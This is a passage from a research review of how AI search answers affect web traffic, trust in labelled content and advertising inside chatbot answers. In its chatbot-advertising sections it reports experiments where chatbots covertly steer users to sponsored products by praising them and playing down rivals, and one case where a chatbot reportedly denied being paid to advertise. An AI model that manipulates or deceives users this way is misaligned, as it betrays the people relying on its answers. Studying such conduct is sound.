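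*The Impact of Google AI Overviews on Publisher Traffic and User Experience* (Agarwal, 2026) reports in its revised abstract that showing AI Overviews cuts visits by 39.8% and raises zero-click searches by 34.5%. The same difference in visits is an increase of about 66% when overviews are hidden, because it is measured from a smaller number.

Two checks support the result. In searches for which Google had no overview to show, the two groups clicked at about the same rate. The researchers also swapped the groups after two weeks, for the roughly 60% of participants who kept the extension. They told Seufert in a podcast interview, *Quantifying the impact of AI Overviews on outbound clicks*, that the results were consistent.

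The overviews reduced visits mainly by making people less likely to leave Google. With an overview, 27% of searches led to at least one visit, compared with 46% without. Searches that led to a visit averaged about 1.4 visits in both cases.

The top-ranked site lost the most visits. It got 12 visits per 100 searches when the overview was at the top of the page and 23 when the extension hid the overview. Overviews lower on the page had no measurable effect, but Google had chosen where to put them, so moving every overview down might not bring the visits back. Links inside the overviews brought in only about 8% of clicks, so a site could not expect much traffic from being cited.

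### Ten visits per hundred searches

The 39.8% applies only to searches with an overview. To find the loss across all searches, the calculation is

visits lost per 100 searches = 100 × share of searches with an overview × (visits per search without it − visits per search with it).

In the April draft, overviews appeared on 42% of searches, which gives 100 × 0.42 × (0.61 − 0.38), or about 10 visits. The June figures also give about 10.

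The totals for all searches offer a rough check on the 39.8% loss in the headlines. The control group made 52 visits per 100 searches and the group without overviews made 64. About two of the 12 extra visits came from searches where the extension had changed nothing, so they are probably due to chance. Google would therefore have sent websites about 62 visits per 100 searches without overviews, which makes the loss about 16%.

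An individual site's loss could be much larger or smaller than 16%. PPC Land reports that searches for information, which made up 71% of the total, led to 26 fewer visits per 100 searches when an overview appeared. Searches for a particular site, or for something to buy or do, showed no clear loss, though there were fewer of them and the estimates are rough. The car-repair site from earlier sections depends on people looking for information. If half its visits came from Google and every one of those searches produced an overview, it would lose about 20% of its visits, the point at which the site in the paywall example did better by starting to charge.

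The lost advertising revenue is small for each person. Over two weeks, people in the group without overviews made about 7.6 more visits from the affected searches than people in the control group. If every site carried advertisements and earned a cent per visit, that would be nearly eight cents per person, or about $2 a year. For 100 million people, it would be about $200 million a year.

Agarwal and Sen expect the loss to grow as Google shows more overviews. If overviews appeared on 80% of searches and each had the same effect as now, websites would lose about 20 visits per 100 searches, a third of what Google would otherwise send them. But Google may have started with the questions that overviews answer best, in which case additional overviews would each take fewer visits from websites than the earlier ones did.

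The loss could also grow as people get used to AI. In the April draft, an overview reduced visits to websites by about 28 per 100 searches among people comfortable with AI tools, and by 15 among the rest. Older people also clicked less when they saw an overview.

### What users and advertisers noticed

The lost visits might be justified if overviews saved people a lot of trouble. A search without a click doesn't show whether an overview helped, because the person may have found the answer or given up. *Measuring User Success in Randomized Search Experiments* (2026) makes this point about search experiments in general.

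Agarwal and Sen asked participants afterwards how satisfied they were with Google, how good its information was and how easily they had found things. The average scores were almost identical with and without overviews. This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because people gave one rating per question for two weeks of searching, and more than half of their searches had involved no overview in either group. Agarwal told Seufert that people might forget a slight gain in convenience by the time they answered. The survey also didn't test whether participants had found the right answer.

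Google has said that overviews send websites better visitors. If overviews mainly removed pointless visits, people in the group without overviews should have left pages immediately more often. Agarwal and Sen found no difference between the two groups in how long people stayed or how often they left quickly. They could not see what people bought, so their results don't rule out that overviews send online shops more valuable visitors.

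Clicks on advertisements stayed flat, which suggests that Google can keep its advertising income while websites lose visits. But ad clicks are so rare that the experiment could have missed a modest change.

Overviews might also have made up for lost clicks by getting people to search more. Over the two weeks, the control group averaged 98 searches each, and the group without overviews made about five fewer. That difference could easily be due to chance, and the true effect of removing overviews could be anything from 22 fewer searches to 12 more. The researchers also counted each person's total visits, so the conclusion that websites lost visits doesn't depend on whether overviews changed how much people searched.

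### Moving the search into a conversation

People sent to AI Mode made 36 visits per 100 searches, compared with 52 in the control group. The AI Mode figure is inflated because a whole conversation with several follow-up questions counted as one search. This is also the least reliable part of the experiment, because many people in the AI Mode group removed the extension or installed another one that forced Google back to a plain list of links.

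The participants who stayed may have been those most content with AI answers, and so the least likely to click. They still rated their satisfaction at about 2.9 out of 5, while the other groups averaged about 4. People who choose AI Mode themselves presumably like it better and may use it for different questions.

In *AI Search as an Information Intermediary*, Shi, Gu and Zhu (2026) examined records from American desktop computers between October 2024 and July 2025. They found that 5.4% of ChatGPT sessions led to a visit to another website, compared with 31.1% of Google searches. Sites funded by advertising also got a smaller share of ChatGPT's referrals than of Google's. However, people often use ChatGPT for tasks that would not lead them to a website anyway, such as drafting a letter.

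On 5 February 2025 OpenAI opened ChatGPT's web search to people without an account. Shi and colleagues used this change as a natural experiment, comparing 945 households that had already been using ChatGPT without logging in with 429 that had used Google's Gemini. Overall, the change had no detectable effect on how often the ChatGPT households used ordinary search engines. But those that had searched relatively little before made 3.7 fewer searches a week, a drop of 36%.

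It is hard to believe that web search in ChatGPT caused the whole drop. The households added only about one ChatGPT session every nine weeks, so each new session would have had to replace about 34 searches. Web search may also have made their existing sessions more useful, but the improvement would have had to be very large to explain the drop. Chance, or some other difference between ChatGPT and Gemini users, could explain part of the result.

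### Wikipedia in three languages

Google made AI overviews a standard part of search in the United States in May 2024. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan (2026), in *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic*, used this rollout to estimate the effect of overviews on visits to Wikipedia. They counted monthly visits from search engines to about half a million articles that exist in both English and German, and to a similar number that exist in both English and French. A surge of interest in a topic such as a volcano should show up in all three languages, while a change in the United States should mostly affect the English version.

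After May 2024, search visits to the English articles fell by 5.45% relative to the German ones and by 4.82% relative to the French. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan put the loss at about 100 million visits a month. Wikipedia carries no advertising, but they estimate that losing that many visits would cost an advertising-funded site between $0.9 million and $3.1 million a month.

A fall of 5% is compatible with the much larger effect in the browser experiment, because the 5% is an average that includes many visits overviews could not have affected. Suppose 40% of search visits to English Wikipedia came from the United States, Google showed an overview for a third of those searches, and each overview cut visits by 40%. Total search visits would then fall by 0.4 × 0.33 × 0.4, or about 5%. The first two numbers are invented for illustration.

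The estimate of the Wikipedia effect is given to two decimal places, which is far more precision than the evidence supports. An earlier version of the study put the effect at about 15%, and *The Impact of AI Search on the Online Content Ecosystem* (Zhang, Cui and Zhang, 2026) still cites that figure. A comparison with Japanese articles, over a shorter period, gives 16.5%. The method also assumes that, without overviews, visits to the English and other versions would have kept moving together. The German result holds if visits would have drifted apart by up to 40% of the largest drift seen before May 2024, and the French result if by up to 35%, which leaves little room for error. ChatGPT could also have caused some of the loss if English speakers took it up faster than German and French speakers did.

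### More conversation on Reddit

The study by Zhang, Cui and Zhang found a gain for Reddit, a discussion site divided into communities, some of them for adult material. Google lists the adult communities in ordinary search results but doesn't quote them in its AI overviews. The researchers compared the two kinds of community, 105,012 in total, before and after August 2024, when Google extended overviews to six more countries. Daily comments in the ordinary communities rose by 12.0% relative to the adult ones.

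The gain was more than twice as large in communities that share advice and personal experience as in those that share facts. This makes sense because an overview can give the correct tyre pressure, but a driver deciding whether to buy a particular old car may want to read what ten owners said about theirs. The extra gain for advice communities largely disappeared after Google launched AI Mode worldwide in August 2025, which let people ask Google follow-up questions without opening the discussion.

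These results need some caution because they count comments rather than visits. Reddit could gain commenters while losing many readers who never comment but still see its advertising. Adult communities are also an odd comparison group, and more than a quarter of the estimated gain comes from a fall in their comments. A change in Google's ranking that favoured ordinary communities at about the same time would have produced the same pattern.

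### Answers on a newspaper's own site

A newspaper that puts AI answers on its own site can keep the readers who ask follow-up questions. *Breaking News Out of the Filter Bubble* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 37,561 readers who used the *Washington Post*'s search box in October and November 2024. Some saw only the usual list of articles, while others also saw an AI answer above it with links to up to five *Post* articles.

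The AI answers on the *Post*'s site reduced article reading by 18% per search, but readers who saw them searched 29% more often, so each person read about 6% more articles overall (1.29 × 0.82 = 1.06). Offsetting an 18% loss takes about 22% more searches. Offsetting the 39.8% loss in the Google experiment would have taken 66% more of the affected searches, and there was no sign that people made them. Even if they had, the extra visits might have gone to other websites, whereas all the extra searches on the *Post*'s site led to the *Post*'s own articles.

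This favours publishers that have large archives and readers who already visit them directly. The car-repair site could add an AI answer to its own search box, but few people would visit the site to use it.

### News sites that blocked AI crawlers

Publishers can also respond by refusing to let AI companies copy their pages. *Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI*, by Zhao and Berman, is the main evidence that they lose readers by doing so. It covers 30 large news sites, 24 of which began blocking AI crawlers, mostly from mid-2023. Because the sites started at different times, Zhao and Berman could compare each site that had just begun blocking with those that hadn't yet or never did.

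Visits to publishers' websites fell by about 7% within six weeks of the publishers blocking AI crawlers. Two commercial estimates of traffic and a panel of American households gave similar figures, though the panel's was too imprecise to rule out no effect. The panel records only people, so the fall is unlikely to be only because crawlers were no longer counted. Zhao and Berman also repeated the analysis 50 times with random blocking dates for the same publishers, and none of the repeats showed as large a fall.

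Even the most precise of the three estimates is consistent with a loss anywhere from under 1% to 13%. The effect is no longer distinguishable from zero after about 20 weeks, and there is no sign of it among smaller news sites.

The explanation is also doubtful. Zhao and Berman suggest that AI assistants mentioned the blocked publishers less, so fewer people thought of going to their sites. But the OpenAI crawler that many publishers blocked collects text for training future models. Six weeks of blocking would not erase what a model already in use had learned about the *New York Times*. Assistants were also sending publishers very few visitors at the time. Some other change that coincided with blocking might be responsible, although the researchers found no relevant changes in the sites' instructions to crawlers.

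However many visits AI overviews take, few sites seem eager to withdraw from them. *Free to Leave, Choosing to Stay* (2026) examines Google's new opt-out from overviews and reports that they were still citing at least 99.5% of sites at the end of the opt-out's first week. The share had not fallen noticeably by mid-November. Sites may fear losing visits, or they may be in the "dead zone" of Peyronnet's model, where staying open is bad for a site but leaving is worse.

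Zhao and Berman also looked at how news sites changed their pages after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, using 100 large retail sites for comparison. Interactive features such as buttons and forms grew by 68% relative to the retailers, and the code that loads advertising and tracks readers grew by 50%. Page sections marked as articles fell by 31%, though that result is less certain. These publishers do not seem to have responded by publishing more text. They may have been trying to earn more from each remaining visit, which would make their pages more cluttered. But page code is a crude measure, because a redesign can change it even if the journalism stays the same.

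The publishers advertised fewer jobs of all kinds, but advertisements for writers and editors declined more slowly than those for other staff. This is weak evidence of how publishers will respond to overviews, which arrived only in May 2024, and not every advertised job is filled.

### Phones, habits and the rest of the web

None of these studies shows how much traffic AI answers take from the web as a whole. The browser experiment covered only desktop computers. An overview fills more of the screen on a phone, so the loss of visits could be larger on phones, but people may search for different things on them. The participants were Americans who take part in paid research. Google has since changed how overviews display their links.

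Two weeks is also too short to show people's long-term habits. Sen told Seufert that people might learn to scroll past overviews, which would return some visits to websites, or Google might move towards AI Mode, which would reduce them further.

Removing AI Overviews for everyone could have a different effect from hiding them from 374 people who didn't know anything was missing. If Google dropped the feature, some users might take their questions to ChatGPT, which rarely sends anyone to a website. Sites might then recover fewer than the 10 visits per 100 searches.

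The experiment also could not detect the slower loss in the economic models, where sites with fewer visitors publish less. Both groups searched the same web, so any decline in its pages would have affected them equally.

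## Experiments on how people respond to machine-made content and to advertising in AI answers

Careful publishers can survive large numbers of cheap machine-made pages if readers recognise those pages and go elsewhere. Users can limit advertising in AI answers only if they notice it and mind it enough to leave. People object strongly to both in surveys, but they react less strongly and less predictably in experiments where they have to choose, buy or give something up.

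### Whether people can tell

For *AI Images, Labels and News Demand* (2025), Adena, Alabrese and colleagues showed 2,870 British adults a real article about protests in California from The Conversation, a news site that academics write for. Some participants saw the original press photograph and others saw a close AI imitation, with or without a line saying where the picture came from. Without that line, 47.2% of those who saw the real photograph thought it was AI-generated, compared with 45.8% of those who saw the imitation. When the photographer was credited, 42.9% still thought the real photograph was AI-generated.

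An experiment with games had a similar result. In *Creative destruction*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) asked players how likely it was that a person had designed the simple computer game they had just tried. The average answer was 59.3% for AI-designed games and 58.2% for human-designed games.

Experts may do better with prose. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025), readers compared pairs of passages, one by a person and one by a model, without knowing which was which. When the models worked only from a prompt, 28 readers with postgraduate training in writing strongly preferred the human passages. But 516 other college-educated readers tended to choose the AI passages as better written, in 50–62% of comparisons depending on the model. Even the experts' preference may not last, since in the paper's main result readers preferred models trained on copyrighted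 books to expert human writers.

A magazine for such experts could charge for human work, but a site that earns a cent a visit makes no more from an expert than from anyone else. These experts' taste would therefore do little to keep good writing on the open web.

### What a label changes

Labels could help readers who can't tell whether content is machine-made. Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2025), in *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content*, tested an AI label on news articles with a nationally representative sample of 3,861 people. Those who saw the label thought the article less accurate, but it had few wider effects. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) summarises 13 earlier experiments, with more than 3,000 people, in which disclosing AI use lowered trust, even among people who already suspected that AI had been used.

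*AI Content Labeling and User Engagement on Social Media* reports two experiments, with 325 and 371 people, on Instagram profiles labelled as human-created, AI-enhanced or AI-generated. AI labels reduced engagement, according to Copenhagen Business School's *AI labels reduce social media engagement*, though people reacted differently when AI had only enhanced a person's work.

Content that people rate lower may still persuade them just as much. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026), in *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, had 1,601 Americans read messages about public policies, such as whether colleges should be allowed to pay student athletes. The messages moved opinions by almost 10 percentage points on average, whether the label named an AI or a human expert, and most participants believed the label (Hedrih (2026), in *Slapping an “AI-generated”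 label on political messages*).

In the British photograph experiment, labels made little difference to behaviour either. After reading the article, participants chose whether to sign up for the site's free weekly newsletter. Of those shown the uncredited real photograph, 36.5% signed up, compared with 37.0% to 39.3% in the other three groups. On average, an AI picture did not make readers less likely to sign up, with or without a label.

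People who believed the picture was artificial were about 10 points less likely to sign up for the newsletter, even when the picture was real. Adena and colleagues conclude that belief drives demand. But they could not assign beliefs at random, and they asked about the picture after people had decided on the newsletter, so people who already disliked the site may have been quicker to call its picture fake. If the belief does reduce sign-ups, honest publishers have the same kind of problem as people selling good used cars, because close to half their readers suspect them whatever they publish.

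Labels also give publishers a reason to disclose as little as possible about their use of AI. In *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (2026), a one-line notice about AI use left readers' trust in news articles roughly unchanged, while a detailed notice lowered average trust in lifestyle articles from 9.9 to 9.2 on the study's scale. EU rules have required labels on certain kinds of AI content since 2 August 2026, but a publisher that ignores them might benefit. *Drowning in AI Slop* (2026), which reviews earlier experiments, notes that labelling some AI content can make people more likely to believe misleading AI content that has no label.

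Partial labelling could therefore push the web towards low quality by penalising honest publishers. The effect may be weak in practice, because participants in most of these experiments gave a rating straight after seeing a label, whereas someone looking up how to balance a wheel may never read the label.

### What people will pay for human work

In a survey reported in *Struggle Premium* (2026), 72.9% of respondents said they would pay more for creative work made by a person. Conlon and Schwardmann tested such claims with real money. Amateurs and creative professionals designed simple games by giving instructions to an AI that wrote the code. They could play each version and ask for changes three times. An AI designed the competing games by writing a single set of instructions, without trying the result. Players then said how much they would pay to play a game for at least a minute instead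 of the plain version it started from. The rules made an honest answer their best choice.

In the first of the three studies, players offered an average of 47 cents for the AI's games and 37 cents for the amateurs'. In a later study, the professionals' games also fetched less than the AI's. Before seeing the AI's ideas, amateurs had predicted that their own games would sell for 9 cents more than the AI's, and professionals had predicted 17 cents more.

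Telling players who had designed each game did not detectably change how much more they offered for the AI's games. Across the studies, this premium was 6.8 cents when they didn't know the designer and 6.0 cents when they did. Players remembered the designer correctly for 92.8% of games, so they had not overlooked the information. Abel, an economist who studied what people will pay for creative writing, similarly doubts that people act on their wish to favour human authors.

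These results count against the hope that a "made by a person" label could by itself support a paid, human-only part of the web. They aren't evidence for the low-quality future either, because a web full of machine-made pages isn't bad if people prefer those pages. But a one-minute game is a poor stand-in for much of what people read, because it can't give wrong advice about something important, such as brakes, and players don't follow its designer for years. An AI also wrote the code for every game, so players could never choose to pay for one made without AI.

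### A newspaper that gained from doubt

People who worry about fakes might turn to a source they already know. Campante, Durante and colleagues (2026), in *GenAI Misinformation, Trust, and News Consumption*, tested this with the *Süddeutsche Zeitung*, a leading German newspaper that employs one of the researchers. In February and March 2025, 17,199 people, about 94% of them subscribers, took one of two randomly assigned picture quizzes. In one, they tried to pick out AI-generated images. In the other, they tried to name the countries where real photographs had been taken. They got 28% of the answers right in the AI quiz and 88% in the other.

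The AI quiz raised concern about misinformation by 0.31 standard deviations, a moderate shift. It also lowered trust in news sources, including the newspaper itself, by tiny amounts. An index of trust in the sources dropped by about 0.05 standard deviations. (An earlier abstract by Campante and colleagues gives 0.1.) On a scale from 0 to 3, trust in the *Süddeutsche* fell by less than 1% from its starting level of 2.9, while trust in X and TikTok fell by around 10% from about 0.25.

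Despite the loss of trust, people used the newspaper more. The researchers could follow about 6,000 participants on its website. Over the next three days, those who had taken the AI quiz made 2.5% more daily visits than the others. After five months, about 3% of them had cancelled their subscriptions, compared with about 4% of the other group.

Campante and colleagues explain this with a model in which AI makes every source less reliable, but a good newspaper can limit its own loss of reliability. Readers trust the newspaper a little less but need it more, because the alternatives have lost more reliability. Trust in X and TikTok fell proportionally more, which fits this explanation.

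The effect on visits is too small and short-lived to support a large claim. After five days it was no longer distinguishable from chance. The fall in cancellations lasted longer, but it amounts to about 35 people in groups of roughly 3,000, and given the margin of error it could be anywhere from 0.3 to 2.1 percentage points. It is also hard to see how a four-minute quiz could affect cancellations months later. A survey of a different sample in February 2026 found no effect on concern or trust.

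The experiment supports the closed-spaces future, in the form of subscriptions to well-known publications. But it mostly shows that such a publication can keep subscribers, and gives little evidence on whether it can attract new ones. The quiz had no effect on how much people said they would pay, and visits rose among the newspaper's heaviest readers but not among its lightest. The car-repair site, which strangers visit once, would have no such loyal readers.

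### Chatbots that sell

Assistants have an advantage over ordinary advertisements because they can adapt their arguments to the user. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 Americans who regularly read e-books to choose a book from a catalogue of about 5,500. Participants used either a search page or a chatbot running one of five leading models of the time. The researchers marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored, so someone choosing blindly would pick a sponsored book 20% of the time.

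| How the system promoted sponsored books | Participants who chose one | Accuracy in naming the promoted books |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade without being noticed | 40.7% | 9.5% |

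The last column counts anyone who noticed no bias as zero.

Moving from a search page to a conversation made little difference to the share of people who chose a sponsored book, but instructing the chatbot to persuade more than doubled it. The chatbots praised the sponsored books, and people chose one most often when the chatbot also cast doubt on the other books or described them flatly. This is harder to catch than an ordinary advertisement, because a lukewarm sentence about a rival product contains no promotional text to find. *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026) notes that software can reliably find promotional text inserted into an answer, but that the evidence for this doesn't cover subtler framing.

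Salvi and colleagues found no significant effect of the warning and labels on people's choices, but this doesn't show that labels are useless. The 5.7-point difference has a margin of error of nearly seven points either way, so the labels could have cut sponsored choices by as much as 12 points. The researchers also recruited the group with labels about two weeks later than the group without them.

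People often miss advertising outside AI answers too. *Paid to Look Like Truth* (2026) cites a study of 800 adults in which only 9% recognised native advertising, which imitates the articles around it. Those who recognised it trusted the publisher less.

The researchers offered participants in the book experiment a dollar in place of the book they had chosen. About a third kept the book, with no reliable difference between the groups. After the researchers revealed which books they had promoted, that share fell by about five points among people whom a chatbot had tried to persuade, or roughly one in seven of those who had kept their book. It barely changed among people who had used the search page.

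This is the strongest experimental support for a future of advertising-funded assistants. In the model from Zhang, Jiao and colleagues, an assistant's owner limits advertising because it drives users away. In this experiment, people who used the chatbots were more satisfied than those who used the search page, even when the chatbot was steering them. An owner might therefore lose few users until someone exposed the practice. But the experiment covers only one session and one kind of product. Participants weren't spending their own money, and the catalogue came from lists of readers' favourite books, so steering them did little harm. People may resist more when buying tyres, or after a recommendation has disappointed them.

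In an experiment they describe in ProMarket, Amit Zac and Michal Gal gave 265 participants €15 to buy an item of clothing on Amazon and let them keep the change. Those who took advice from a chatbot spent more than those who used ordinary search, even though they reported less trust in the chatbot than the others had in search. A chatbot instructed to steer them towards expensive items raised spending by over a euro, but the clothes had no better customer ratings. Ordinary ChatGPT and Gemini also raised spending, apparently because they favour established brands. An assistant without advertisements can therefore still benefit large advertisers.

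### Advertising in plain sight

The advertisements that OpenAI began testing in ChatGPT in 2026 are much less aggressive. According to *ChatGPT Shows Ads*, they appear at the bottom of the chat, are clearly labelled and do not influence the answer. OpenAI reported in March that the test had "no impact on consumer trust metrics" and that few people dismissed the advertisements. The company has an obvious interest in that result, and the few dismissals could also mean that people didn't notice the advertisements. Still, the finding is plausible for a separate box under an answer. The closest match in the book experiment is the neutral chatbot, which had little effect on choices. In the same experiment, a chatbot that argued for the sponsor's books steered more than twice as many people to them, which shows why a company might be tempted to let sponsors influence answers.

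People may react badly if they find out that an assistant has put advertising in its answers. In *GenAI Advertising*, Tang, Sun and colleagues (2024) gave 179 people a chatbot based on older OpenAI models, which worked product mentions into its answers for two thirds of them. People rated answers with unlabelled advertising as more credible and helpful than answers without advertising. About half of those shown a "sponsored" label missed it. After learning of the advertising, many called it manipulative or intrusive. Around 18 asked the chatbot about the products or told it to stop, and one complained that the chatbot had denied being paid to advertise.

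*Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses* (2026) reports a survey of 48 people in which 64.6% called advertising in AI answers unacceptable and 4.2% called it acceptable. The sample is too small for these percentages to be precise. The survey also can't show how many people would leave an otherwise good assistant because of ads, just as the survey about human-made work couldn't predict what players would pay for a game.

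### The price of quitting alone

*When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2025) shows that people can use a product heavily and still wish it did not exist, although heavy use is usually good evidence that they are glad it does. For example, a student may use TikTok because everyone else does but prefer that nobody used it. The researchers tested for this by comparing how much money students would want for quitting alone with how much they would want if everyone quit together.

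They asked more than 1,000 American college students about closing their accounts for four weeks. Each student first said how much money they would need to quit while everyone else stayed. They then named a price for quitting if the other participants at their university were quitting too. Finally, they said whether they would want payment, or would give up money, for all the participants to quit at once, themselves included. The choices could have real consequences, so students had a reason to answer honestly. The 2023 working paper by Bursztyn and colleagues gives these averages for users of each platform:

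| | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| To quit alone | Wanted $59 | Wanted $47 |
| To quit when the others were quitting | Wanted $40 | Wanted $36 |
| For everyone to quit together | Would pay $28 | Would pay $10 |

*Product market traps in social media*, a June 2026 policy brief by Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, gives slightly lower figures for TikTok of $55, $39 and $24.

TikTok's existence made 64% of its users worse off, and Instagram's made 48% of its users worse off. By the usual measure, TikTok still looks like a great benefit, because 93% of its users wanted money to give it up. The figures in the table imply that being off TikTok while everyone else stays is $87 worse than being off it together (59 + 28). The most common reason users gave for staying was fear of missing out.

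Taken literally, the averages also imply that a typical user would be $68 better off (40 + 28) if the others quit and they alone stayed. Fear of missing out can't account for that, so some students may also have been expressing disapproval of TikTok or concern for their classmates. The researchers ran the same test on map apps and found that students did not want everyone to lose them, which rules out a general dislike of phone apps but not a particular dislike of TikTok.

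The second row of the table raises another difficulty with calling this a trap. In the strict sense, a trap requires a better state that would last once people reached it, but about 70% of TikTok users still wanted payment to stay away when the other participants were leaving. If everyone quit for a month and was then free to return, many probably would. This looks more like a prisoner's dilemma, which needs a lasting rule or agreement to solve. However, the experiment could remove only participating students, and people might feel less need to return if their friends elsewhere had left too. The experiment also depended on recruiting two thirds of a university's students, which participants thought had about a 45% chance of happening for Instagram.

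Measuring the same two prices could show whether people value AI answers as much as their use suggests. Suppose a driver would have to be paid $5 to give up AI Overviews for a month, but would pay $1 for nobody to have them if that kept car-repair sites open. The driver would keep using the overviews while preferring a web without them. Unlike with TikTok, the reason would not be a fear of being left out, because nobody feels left out when a friend reads an AI Overview. The harm would come from sites closing, which one user could not prevent by giving up the overviews. People can only put a price on that harm if they know about it, so an experiment run before many sites had closed might miss most of it.

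The social media results bear more directly on the retreat into closed spaces. They help explain why people who dislike the big public platforms stay on them. They also suggest that people will leave more readily in groups, since friends who move together to an invitation-only chat keep much of what each would have missed by leaving alone.

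## Records of traffic to websites

Traffic records cover what the experiments left out, such as phones, whole years and particular publishers. But they reflect elections, paywalls, changes in Google's ranking and anything else that affects traffic, as well as AI answers. A fall in visits after May 2024, when Google introduced AI Overviews across the United States, could therefore have several causes.

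The records also differ in what they measure. A visit is one person's stay on a site and may include several page views. An impression is one display of a link, and the click-through rate is the share of impressions that lead to a click.

### What 900 Americans clicked

The rates mentioned earlier for clicks on ordinary results, 8% of visits to Google results pages with an AI summary and 15% of visits to pages without one, come from Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025). Pew followed 900 American adults who had let an app record their browsing. In March 2025 they made 68,879 different Google searches, 18% of which produced an AI summary. They clicked a link inside the summary on only 1% of visits to pages that had one. They ended their browsing on 26% of pages with a summary, compared with 16% of pages without one.

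Pew knew which addresses people had visited but not what Google had shown them, so it ran the same searches again between 7 and 17 April. Some searches must have ended up in the wrong group because Google had added or dropped a summary in the meantime. Random mistakes like these make the gap look smaller than it is. Pew also counted a click only if the next page matched a link in the April results, so it would have missed clicks on results that had since disappeared. This may partly explain why its click rates are so much lower than those in Agarwal and Sen's browser experiment.

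Google's choice of which searches get a summary is a larger problem, and it makes the gap look bigger than it is. Google produced one for 60% of searches that began with a question word, but for only 8% of searches of one or two words.

Even if the summaries caused the whole gap, websites lost only about one click per 100 searches in March 2025, or roughly 7% of the clicks they would have had. People clicked a link on 9% of visits with a summary and 15% of visits without one, and summaries appeared on 18% of searches (0.18 × 6 ≈ 1). Google has since shown overviews much more often, on 42% of searches in the browser experiment of January 2026, so Pew's panel is a poor guide to present losses.

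### The biggest news sites

In September 2026 Axios published a chart of American traffic to top news sites, based on estimates from the measurement company Similarweb. The estimated total fell from about 68 million visits in November 2024 to 47.6 million in August 2026 (Flynn and Fischer, 2026, *Link economy breaks as AI reshapes web traffic*). *Axios says AI is breaking the link economy* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reports that the chart covers roughly 100 sites.

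The Axios figures are far too small to be monthly totals. Tobitt (2026), in *Traffic to 10 biggest US news websites down a third*, also used Similarweb's estimates and found 406 million American visits to the *New York Times* alone in July 2026. The 50 biggest news sites had 3.1 billion between them, or 100 million a day, so the Axios figures are too small even for a daily total. They would make sense as a monthly average per site. The 50 biggest sites averaged 62 million visits each, and a list twice as long would have a lower average because it includes smaller sites. This is an inference from the size of the numbers, but the fall is 30% whatever the unit, provided the same unit was used throughout.

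The starting month matters more. November 2024 had a presidential election, when news sites are unusually busy. Tobitt removes seasonal swings by comparing the same month in different years, but July 2024 was also exceptional because of an attempt to kill Donald Trump and Joe Biden's withdrawal from the race. Visits to the 50 biggest sites fell by 37% from that month, but by about 22% from July 2023, when they had 4 billion visits.

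Tobitt's list covers only the biggest sites in July 2026, so it leaves out any that shrank enough to drop off, and the true decline is probably somewhat larger. Similarweb's figures are also third-party estimates, and its methods change. Brooker (2026), in *World's biggest news websites ranking*, notes that the company has changed how it counts visits to the BBC, which makes the BBC's rise to first place hard to interpret.

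### Visits that never came through a search

At the largest sites, visits from search did not fall much more than other visits, which suggests that AI answers on Google were not the main cause of these losses.

| Change to July 2026 | All visits since July 2023 | Search visits since July 2023 | All visits since July 2024 | Search visits since July 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten biggest sites | −18% | −11% | −32% | −31% |
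| 11th to 20th | −20% | −15% | −36% | −46% |
| 50 biggest | −22% | about −25% | −37% | −42% |

The figures come from Tobitt, except for the two three-year changes in the last row, which follow from the totals and the average share of visits from search.

Search accounted for 32% of visits in July 2024 and 30% in July 2026. Applying these shares to the totals implies that the 50 sites lost about 640 million monthly visits from search and nearly 1.2 billion from everywhere else. In the browser experiment, overviews reduced visits from Google by about 16%. If the same were true for news sites, they would lose only about 5% of all their visits.

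Other explanations therefore have to account for much of the decline. Clarkson-Bennett (2026), in *Habitual Publisher Traffic Is Collapsing*, argues that people had been losing the habit of visiting publishers for some time. Fewer typed in a site's address or searched for its name, and AI Overviews that answer factual questions can't explain that. He concludes that AI is not the root cause. In 2025 Search Engine Land similarly reported an argument that news traffic had probably peaked in 2024, because the market was saturated, habits were changing and more sites had paywalls. The BBC fell five places in the American ranking as it introduced a paywall.

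Social networks have also sent fewer people to websites. BuzzFeed grew by getting its articles shared on Facebook, but those referrals have plummeted, according to PPC Land. Direct visits, internal links and its app now bring 63% of its traffic. A site can reach such a share without gaining loyal readers, because the share rises when other sources shrink.

Some of the audience has followed individual writers and video makers. American visits to Substack rose by 179% in the three years to July 2026, and visits from search nearly quadrupled. People looking for something to read evidently still clicked on Google's results, but some of those clicks went to sites other than newspapers.

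However, AI could also have reduced visits that don't come through Google. Someone who asks ChatGPT for the overnight news may no longer open a newspaper's home page, and a site that gets fewer visitors from search has fewer chances to turn them into regular readers. Neither effect would appear in the search column. Clarkson-Bennett's argument explains the losses that began before AI answers better than it explains how fast traffic has fallen since.

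### Small publishers

Small publishers have lost the largest share of their search traffic. Chartbeat, whose software counts readers on thousands of publishers' sites, found that over two years search referrals fell by 60% at small publishers, 47% at medium ones and 22% at large ones. Axios' *Small publishers hit hardest by search traffic declines* (2026) defines small as 1,000 to 10,000 page views a day and large as more than 100,000.

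If the car-repair site got half its visits from search and lost 60% of those, its total visits would fall by 30%. In the earlier paywall example, charging readers became the better business after a loss of 20%. But AI answers may not have caused the whole decline in search visits, because a change in Google's ranking that favoured well-known names would also hurt small sites most.

Across all the publishers Chartbeat measures, weekly page views fell by only 6% between 2024 and 2025, which Axios calls normal for a year after an election. This differs from Similarweb's figures partly because Similarweb counts visits and Chartbeat counts page views. If a site's visits fall from 1,000 to 900 but the average visitor opens 1.6 pages instead of 1.5, visits drop by 10% and page views by only 4%. Chartbeat did find more readers moving from one page of a site to another, as well as more direct visits.

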